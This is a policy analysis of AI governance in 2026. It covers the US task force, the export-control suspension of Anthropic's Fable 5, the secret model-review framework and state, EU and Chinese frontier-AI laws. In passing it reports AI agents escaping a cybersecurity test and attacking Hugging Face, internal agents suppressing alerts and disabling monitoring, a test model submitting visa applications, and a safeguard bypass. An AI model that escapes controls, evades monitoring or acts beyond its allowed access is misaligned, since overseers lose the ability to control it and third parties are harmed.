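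On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff.

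A State Department spokesman told Gold (2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*) that the Super Intelligence Force's first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. The Force formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

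On 3 December the Force met the six signatories, with SpaceX attending for Musk's AI business, and they agreed on dates. The table lists these dates and what the accord and the December statement leave open. The dates come from The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and from Stan.

| Commitment | Date agreed in December | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards must be, and what happens if a model fails them |
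| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Its size, and whether it can stop a training run or a release |
| Outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Its qualifications and access, when it must finish, and who sees the results |
| Board committee | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | Whether it reports to anyone outside the company |

Companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may accept the job without knowing the standards it will apply. This could be an advantage if the auditor helps improve the standards, but it could also let a company choose an auditor first and then write standards it knows it can meet.

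### How does the accord compare with earlier promises?

The main improvement over the 2023 commitments is that officials are following up on the accord. The White House created no way to monitor the earlier commitments, and a company could ignore one for years without having to explain itself. Nine weeks after the accord, officials had met the signatories and obtained dates for promises that originally had none. In January, anyone will be able to ask a company whether it has hired an auditor, much as they could ask the Seoul signatories for their frameworks.

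However, the dates mostly concern whether a company has set something up, and the accord is vague about how well it must work. The companies promise "robust" controls without defining the word. "Unintended" is also hard to apply to a hacking test, where the developer wants the model to break into some systems and not others. After an escape, the company could argue about which actions it had intended. A more useful commitment would require companies to list the systems a model may access in each test, and to treat access to any other system as an incident.

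An outside audit is potentially the strongest of the four commitments, because it addresses the main weakness of studies that rely on published documents. An auditor with enough access can examine test results and security practices that the company would never make public. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the commitments don't require it to publish the findings. Anthropic's redactions to METR's review show why a publication requirement matters. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted in New Vision, regards the audit as the most potent part of the document but says it won't prevent incidents.

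The commitments are also the same for companies with different businesses. Wang and colleagues identified this as a fault in the 2023 promises and recommended separate commitments for different parts of the supply chain. Nvidia, for example, trains some models but mainly sells chips. Controls on model behaviour make sense for its models, but a promise to report unusually large purchases of computing power would be more useful for its chip sales.

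Competitive pressure remains because the accord does not commit companies to delay or withhold an unsafe model. A company whose auditor finds a serious fault must fix it, but may be able to keep selling the model meanwhile. A company that pauses voluntarily has no matching promise from Microsoft, Amazon or foreign developers under the accord. The six companies could reduce this pressure among themselves by agreeing on common standards at their regular meetings, but that would also raise the antitrust questions that Winter and Bullock want governments to clarify.

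It is unclear how strong the threat of a law is in this case. Senators are negotiating a power to block unsafe models. At the UN in September, over 20 governments, including Germany's and Canada's, said that testing and outside review of the most advanced models should be compulsory, New Vision reports. The United States, Britain, China, Russia and France did not join them. The Senate negotiations and the governments' call for compulsory testing both give companies a reason to show that voluntary measures work. But the president, who could veto a law, told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. In the earlier worked example, his position would lower the chance of a law whether or not the companies kept their promise, and so reduce the benefit of keeping it.

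The Force's members can put pressure on individual companies in other ways. Michael's department, the Pentagon, is a major customer and could require a completed audit before it buys a model. Ferguson's agency, the FTC, could investigate a company that falsely claimed to comply. Neither official needs a new AI law to do this, but the accord doesn't commit them to act. Politics may also make them reluctant. The Force answers to the White House, the president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will, and AI executives and investors were among the largest donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with him. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million. These donations don't prove favouritism, but they are a reason for someone outside the administration to see the audits too.

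## How did the US government influence AI releases in 2026?

Three months before AI companies signed the September accord, the US government made Anthropic take its two most capable models offline. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that let developers choose whether to show new models to the government.

### From Mythos Preview to an abandoned order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could exploit flaws in major operating systems on its own. The company didn't release it to the public, but gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own software before criminals had a similar tool. Anthropic wanted to add about 70 more, but the White House objected, citing national security and doubting that the company had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and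 the government.

Until then, the administration had opposed most AI regulation. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on 4 May that officials were considering having the Pentagon test models used by federal, state and local governments. The next day, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

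Developers also heard that they should release more. *Leviathan Waking*, an essay by the policy analyst Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, recalls that David Sacks first played down Mythos, then praised OpenAI for widely releasing GPT-5.5, which he considered about as capable.

In May, Trump nearly signed an executive order that included a 90-day review of new models. Ferren and Nguyen explain that he withdrew it because of concerns that such a long wait would make US laboratories less competitive with China.

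### What did the June order promise?

The version Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, cut the review to 30 days. It gave agencies 60 days to set up the classified cyber test and to design a framework for voluntary early access with developers. Each developer would choose its trusted partners together with the government. The order also provides for protecting a developer's secrets and intellectual property.

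Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits only what officials may do under section 3, so it does not guarantee that companies will never need permission. Section 5(a) preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and section 5(c) prevents companies from enforcing any part of the order in court.

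The order couldn't have created a licensing system by itself. Just Security points out that the president would have needed a new law from Congress or an existing statute, and the order invokes no such statute. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that section 3 still sets up something a mandatory system would need, a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

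### The release and withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners. In tests reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public.

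Anthropic had no formal review to complete because the framework did not exist yet. But it had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Accounts differ on whether any official approved the release. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, says in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026) that Anthropic had permission. Ball thinks Anthropic released Fable without explicit approval.

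Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models, then found and reported a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of the report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail.

Accounts of the hours before the order conflict. An unnamed senior White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Ball understood that officials had demanded the model's withdrawal and Anthropic had not complied. Anthropic called the dispute a misunderstanding and said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness.

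The order applied to foreigners, but Anthropic took both models offline for Americans too because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. With more time, it could perhaps have kept the models available to some verified American customers, so the short notice was a major reason the export restriction became a complete withdrawal.

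### What legal power did Commerce use?

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that a new regulation normally requires. The order could cover people inside the United States because, according to Lawfare, the "deemed export" rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as exporting it to that person's home country.

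The Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, but using one to cut off every foreigner's access to a service was new. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which let lawyers examine its legal basis. A Harvard Law Review blog essay calls it odd that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of users. That rule is a strange basis for cutting off a Canadian hospital or Anthropic's own researchers. The essay also questions whether letting people use a model over the internet is an export at all. The letter also cited the Export Control Reform Act's power over emerging technologies, according to HEAL Security. That power seems a more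 natural fit for a new AI model.

Lawfare called the legal framework at least "facially plausible", though it wrote this before the legal basis was public. The two sides resolved the matter by negotiation, so no court ruled on how far the power extends. In July the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

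### How did access return?

Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June the Commerce Department cleared it for "certain trusted partners" in a letter that, according to Fortune (2026), did not mention Fable 5. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes some sense, because officials could vet a short list of organisations much more easily than Fable's users.

Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Public access to Fable returned the next day.

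Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company also says that researchers at CAISI, Commerce's own testing body, examined both the new safeguards and those in place when the department acted, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Outsiders have only Anthropic's account of that assessment. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the June order.

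The settlement covered much more than the repair of one weakness. According to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic would look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 would go only to approved US organisations. Anthropic separately promised to give the government early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing power for the government's tests. Much of this continued earlier cooperation, but the company agreed to the terms while two of its products were off the market.

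### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when the government asked it to start with a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI gave them a preview on 26 June. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that Sam Altman announced this as "bad news". In a statement quoted by the risk consultancy RANE (2026), OpenAI said that such a process should not "become the long-term default". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved the general release, which took place on 9 July, 13 days after the preview.

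By then Anthropic and OpenAI were both asking for a written process to replace case-by-case decisions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework due under the June order could have provided one. A White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the administration would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it.

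On 4 August White House staff went through the AI model evaluation framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. The White House did not plan to publish it. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, objects to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Forlini also notes that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July, apparently without a dispute.

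*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people familiar with the framework who said it would not apply to open-weight models. These models were still less capable than the best American ones, which is a reason to test them less urgently. But nobody could withdraw an open-weight model within hours, the way Anthropic withdrew Fable. McGuire had already asked in June what would happen once an open-weight model matched Mythos. He thought officials couldn't permit its release if they applied the reasoning behind the Fable order consistently.

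Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that the preview had largely left out open-source developers and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the text published. The framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed things outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

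Keeping a cyber test secret makes it harder to game, but that doesn't justify hiding how long a decision may take or how a company can contest it.

### The autumn releases

In September Anthropic released new models and changed the safeguards that had interrupted its customers' work. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) says the new safeguards addressed a major complaint from developers. Anthropic's promise of early government access would have applied to these models if they materially advanced abilities relevant to national security. Because the framework is secret, the public can't tell from a launch announcement alone whether the government tested a model, asked for changes or simply let the release go ahead.

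Delays are just as hard to interpret. Axios reports that people had expected OpenAI's next model, Astra, earlier in the summer, but that the company paused some work after its agents hacked Hugging Face. A model could therefore be late because of the company's own caution, a government request or an ordinary schedule change. The public record of government influence is much better for June and July than for the autumn.

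| Government action in 2026 | Could the company legally refuse? | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| Order of 2 June on early access | Yes | The full order, but not the classified test |
| Letter of 12 June on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No, unless it obtained a licence | A copy that Bloomberg published |
| Request in June to limit GPT-5.6 | Probably, since no order is public | OpenAI's account |
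| August testing framework | Yes, as officials describe it | Press reports about the text |

### Voluntary review or licensing in practice?

The government calls the review voluntary, a description that fits Google's release best. Companies had cooperated on tests before the June order, and Matthew Ferren expected leading laboratories to take part, if only to avoid stricter regulation later. OpenAI also complied with a request, though no public order required it to.

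However, the withdrawal of Fable made later requests harder to refuse, because companies now know that Commerce can take a product off the market in an evening. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, therefore calls the programme voluntary "in name only". If a company refused a request, released its model and suffered no penalty, that would be strong evidence against this view. According to the White House, Anthropic refused to cooperate on 12 June and received a binding order the same day.

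Ball had predicted this when Trump signed the June order. In Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he argues that the supposedly voluntary programme was a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". He also thinks nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to pass. His criticism carries extra weight because he describes himself as predisposed to sympathise with the administration's decisions. He doesn't object to strong government involvement in itself, and considers it inevitable for models this powerful.

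"Licensing" describes the government's role in the release of GPT-5.6 better than its role in Fable's. OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 until officials agreed, as it would under a licensing system. Anthropic released Fable before the government intervened, so Commerce used something closer to a power to block. Lutnick's wording also supports Ball. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". But two cases within a month are weak evidence of a permanent system, and the public record doesn't show whether later models also waited for government approval.

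An ordinary licensing system also gives applicants some protection. When the FDA refuses a drug, it must give its reasons in writing, and the company can appeal within the agency and then to the courts. Anthropic had to wait for the government to agree, with no written standard to meet.

### Was it improvised, or a justified emergency step?

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute sees no system at all. In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (2026), he calls the events "vibe policymaking" and notes that two weeks after Fable's return, the government had still not given official notice of what had triggered or ended the restrictions. Other evidence supports his view. Federal agencies treated Anthropic inconsistently, since the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk while Commerce had an agreement to test its models. Kessler's testimony also confirms that no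 other agency reviewed the decision.

This criticism is separate from the doubts about Commerce's legal authority, since improvised action can still be lawful. It can also be right in an emergency. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the government's case that officials who fear foreigners could obtain dangerous abilities should stop access first and argue about the technical details afterwards. Commerce could restore Fable later, but nobody could take back what attackers had already learned from it. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

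The emergency argument depends on whether stopping Fable would have kept dangerous abilities from anyone. Anthropic tested less capable models, including a Chinese one, and found that they could identify the same software flaws. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. If that is right, taking Fable offline deprived defenders of a useful tool and did little to hinder attackers. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, and Commerce has not published contrary evidence.

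McGuire, who thinks the underlying risks are real, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that he didn't know whether this weakness needed a fix within half a day. Officials may not have known either on 12 June, which is the best defence of the government's actions in the first few days. That defence weakens with time, because the government could have compared Fable with other models fairly quickly. Sacks wrote that the administration wanted Fable back in general release "as soon as possible" (InfoQ, 2026), which suggests that officials did not intend a permanent ban.

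Besides the emergency explanation, Stamos offers another, that officials wanted to punish Anthropic because they disliked it. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court and had opposed the administration on several AI policies. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that hostility wasn't the whole explanation, because OpenAI had no comparable dispute. But OpenAI could discuss the terms before its launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw models that customers were already using. Hostility may have made the government act more harshly even if its security concern was sincere.

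### What could a company have relied on?

In June, a developer could not depend on any of its apparent sources of reassurance. The executive order gave it no rights enforceable in court, and officials' public statements conflicted. Anthropic had tested with the government before the launch, but that didn't help it. Export regulations are public, but an "is informed" letter is a confidential instruction to one company, so a developer can't check in advance whether it will receive one.

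Stamos contrasts this with aviation. When US regulators ground a Boeing aircraft, the company knows which rule it broke and what it must do before the plane can fly again, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate to find out what would satisfy the government. Ball thinks Anthropic should have seen that its political position required more caution, whatever the law said. One reader of his essay replied that Anthropic had already briefed the security agencies and limited access to Mythos, and asked what else it could have done. Anthropic could have waited for the August framework, but that would have delayed Fable by about two months, and an approved model could still have turned out to have a weakness.

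Anthropic is drafting part of the missing standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, in the form of a scale for rating methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. The scale considers how much a method adds to what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could discover it. Bailey wants each level of severity to have a set response, so that companies and officials know in advance what will happen after a finding. Anthropic proposed the scale after the dispute, and the June finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. The government therefore has reason to check the scale independently before adopting it.

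The Atlantic Council's proposals would also bind the government. Commerce would have to publish its criteria, a notice period and a way to appeal. Before suspending a widely used model, officials would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed them with new evidence. That limit would not have shortened the Fable order, which lasted 18 days, but a written finding would have shown what officials believed while there was still time to challenge them. The harm requirement seems too strict, because it would stop the government from acting on a serious weakness until somebody had exploited it. A finding of imminent harm would be a better test.

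Published criteria would also affect who reports weaknesses. Amazon's research led to the withdrawal of a product that Amazon hosts. If reporting a flaw could lead to a product's withdrawal, other companies may hesitate to report one, while a competitor might be too eager to. The Atlantic Council raises a similar concern about developers' disclosures to CAISI and recommends that review not depend on what companies volunteer.

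Customers had even less to rely on than Anthropic. Few businesses depended on Fable because it had been available for only three days. Stamos warns that similarly withdrawing an established model would have caused serious failures around the world. He expects companies, especially foreign ones, to keep an open-weight model as a backup. The US government couldn't switch off such a model, and the government's testing framework reportedly wouldn't cover it.

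## What do the binding laws in force require, and what have they changed?

Developers can read a statute before they release a model, unlike the order that took Anthropic's Fable offline. By December 2026, California's SB 53, the EU's rules for general-purpose models and China's rules for generative AI services applied to developers. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on 1 January 2027.

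### California makes companies keep their own promises

SB 53 is a reduced version of the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) explains that legislators dropped the most disputed parts, including a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. What remained is mostly disclosure, but unlike ordinary disclosure laws, SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they must publish.

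AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists ten topics that a framework must address. They include how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and give a reason.

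California's law does not set a limit on acceptable risk, so a company can choose a loose one. The law partly makes up for this by banning a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, though the company has a defence if it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside testers. It can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can ask for it later.

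The whistleblower protection is narrower than its supporters wanted. It covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for limiting who qualifies. An engineer on an unrelated team who saw something alarming would have to rely on California's general protection for employees who report violations of the law.

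Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, for breaches of SB 53's rules on frameworks, reports and public statements. Employees covered by the whistleblower rules can sue a company that breaks those rules, and can ask for a court order and their legal fees.

### New York adds an office, and Illinois adds auditors

The three state laws have much in common. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. Illinois took many of its core duties from both laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

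New York's main addition is a specialised office in its Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the office can write rules, so it could clarify a vague duty without waiting for the legislature. Large developers will pay for its administration through assessments, according to the bill summary on BillTrack50. New York therefore has a better chance of building regulatory capacity than if the law only gave an existing agency more filings to handle. The act has no separate section on whistleblowers, although the state's general labour law protects employees who report some public dangers.

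New York weakened other parts of the act during negotiations. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the original maximum penalties as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final maximums are $1 million and $3 million. Legislators also removed a requirement for independent audits. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes this removal to months of negotiations with heavy industry influence.

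Illinois kept the audit requirement, so a large developer will have to hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The reporting and whistleblower duties begin in January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework and audit duties don't begin until January 2028.

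These audits compare a company's conduct with its own framework, so a company with weak standards could pass. They should still make it harder for a company to publish a good plan and then ignore it. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois approach to securities law, in which the state requires accurate information but does not judge whether an investment is good.

### The EU combines a voluntary code with a power to withdraw models

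Under the EU's AI Act, developers of nearly all general-purpose models offered in the EU have basic duties, mainly concerning documentation and copyright. Developers of free, openly published models are exempt from most of the documentation duties unless the models pose systemic risk. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also reduce the risks, secure the weights, report serious incidents and test the models, including by simulating attacks.

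A developer can show that it meets these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta must still meet the duties and show in some other way that it does.

The code fills in details that the Act leaves open. Its safety chapter requires a developer to define levels of risk it will not accept, decide before release whether a model stays below them, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model. It also requires developers to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm to health within fifteen. Because the code is easier to revise than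 the Act, officials can adjust these details as the technology changes.

European officials have much stronger powers than their counterparts in the three US states. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Heron's developer had annual revenue of $2 billion, the maximum would be $60 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

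Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model. Those with models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have longer to bring them into compliance, until 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones the rules for high-risk uses to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It does not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models.

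By early December 2026, the Commission had therefore had the power to fine these developers for only four months. It has to gather evidence and hear a company's defence before it can impose a penalty, so it is too early to judge the law by its fines. Earlier improvements could have come from the duties, the code or practices that companies already had.

### China checks services before the public can use them

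China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people, a description broad enough to cover most chatbots. Formally the provider only files information and doesn't apply for a licence, but in practice officials test and question the service, and the provider waits for them to accept the filing before launching. The process is therefore close to approval before release.

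Companies prepare for this using a technical standard that the government's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 and later became the basis of a national standard. The 2024 standard lists 31 risks in five groups, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, infringement of other people's rights and unfair commercial practices. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It draws at least 1,000 of them for a test, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider separately tests whether the model refuses questions it should refuse and answers questions it should answer.

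The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 302 registered services at the end of 2024 and 346 at the end of March 2025, so an authority can evidently process many AI products before release. Companies that build an application on a registered model can use a simpler local procedure, which reduces the national regulator's work.

But the system mostly examines what a service says to the public. It does not cover models that a company develops and uses only internally, and its tests focus more on unlawful content than on hacking or loss of control. CAISI, the US government's testing body, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for comparable US models. CAISI is part of a rival government, and it tested downloaded weights, which may behave differently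 from the company's registered service. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat registration as proof that a model resists misuse.

Chinese officials can order a provider to correct a fault or suspend its service, but neither they nor the European Commission can recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

| Law | When it applies | Stage it acts on | Can officials use it to stop a product? |
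|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Release and some internal use | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Release and some internal use, with a statement due before development | No |
| Illinois's law | From 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Release and some internal use | No |
| EU's AI Act, for general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Development and release | Yes, after release |
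| China's Interim Measures | Since August 2023 | Public release and use | Yes, before or after release |

### Did SB 53 make companies safer in its first year?

A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), reviews SB 53 a year after it passed and presents the law as a response to the evidence dilemma. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions, and the information they disclose lets officials check the results and write better rules later.

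The report is mainly advice on how to implement the law. It considers how detailed frameworks should be, which companies to cover and how officials should sort incident reports. It also calls for more capable evaluators and better reporting of serious incidents. Several of its writers and advisers have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the reports. They know the practical problems well, but their recommendations don't measure whether the law reduced any risk.

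It is hard even to show that SB 53 made companies publish more. The legislature found that major developers had already made safety frameworks standard practice, though some reported less than others. Most companies that signed the Seoul promise had published their frameworks before the law took effect. A fair test would compare what each company disclosed before and after January 2026 and look for material the company had no other reason to publish.

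The laws did change the legal consequences of breaking a framework. The American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three states counts this as an advantage of compulsory transparency, because it holds developers to their safety commitments. An early dispute shows how this could work. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had put the model in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The group argued that the company's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging research.

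OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. Before SB 53, such a dispute would have been about the company's reputation. Now the company could owe a penalty depending on how its policy is interpreted. But the company wrote the policy, and the defence for reasonable statements made in good faith gives it some protection if the wording is unclear. New York's power to write rules could help, because an official could require clearer terms before a dispute began.

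Incident counts are an even less reliable guide to safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents escape from tests 100 times in a year and it publishes 10 of the cases. The next year it improves its controls and escapes fall to 60, but a new law makes it publish half of them. The public count rises from 10 to 30 even though the company has become safer. If escapes instead rise to 200 and the company publishes 5% of them, the count stays at 10 despite twice as many escapes.

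California will publish its first anonymised summary of incident reports in 2027. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will struggle to link a change in the totals to a change in any company's behaviour. Better evidence would include the number of escapes per thousand tests, measured the same way over several years, or repeated independent tests of whether a company's monitoring detects misconduct.

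### Did the Hugging Face attack count as a reportable incident?

The most serious known failure of SB 53's first year may not have met the law's definition of a critical safety incident. There are four ways to meet it:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
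- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to produce that behaviour.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July broke out of a cybersecurity test, but nobody has reported a death or injury, and the damage was far below the $1 billion in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The fourth category is the most likely to apply, since a test of hacking ability is not necessarily designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's lawyers could still argue that the agents did not deceive the company, that the risk was not catastrophic, or that the models fell below the compute threshold.

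In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This comes closer to the fourth category because it happened outside a test. To qualify, it would still have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it does.

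A definition of a reportable incident that depends mainly on injury or deception will exclude many near misses. Aviation regulators study near misses because they are far more common than crashes. California could do the same by requiring a report whenever an agent enters a system without permission, even if no one is hurt. Companies would then report more minor events, so the state would need staff to sort the reports.

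### California's case against OpenAI relies on older law

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI's foundation and its operating company over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws on its title page, the Unfair Competition Law and the law on public nuisance. Neither mentions AI or has a compute threshold.

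The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models under strict control while ignoring its own policies and missing signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack began. California courts do not require proof of intent to deceive under this law, so the state could win on this point even if OpenAI's staff believed what they said. The ban on "unlawful" practices also lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other statutes.

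The nuisance claim depends on harm to rights the public shares. Bonta argues that unsafe experiments endanger any computer connected to the internet. OpenAI can answer that the July attack affected one company and that a possible future attack is too uncertain to be a nuisance today. In California, makers of lead paint paid $305 million to settle a nuisance claim in 2019, but several counties and a city lost one against opioid manufacturers at trial in 2021.

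The investigation has already uncovered information that OpenAI had not published. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The complaint also accuses the company of answering subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with the attorney general. He also said the suit singled OpenAI out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

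The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both defendants, the penalty would be only $400,000:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

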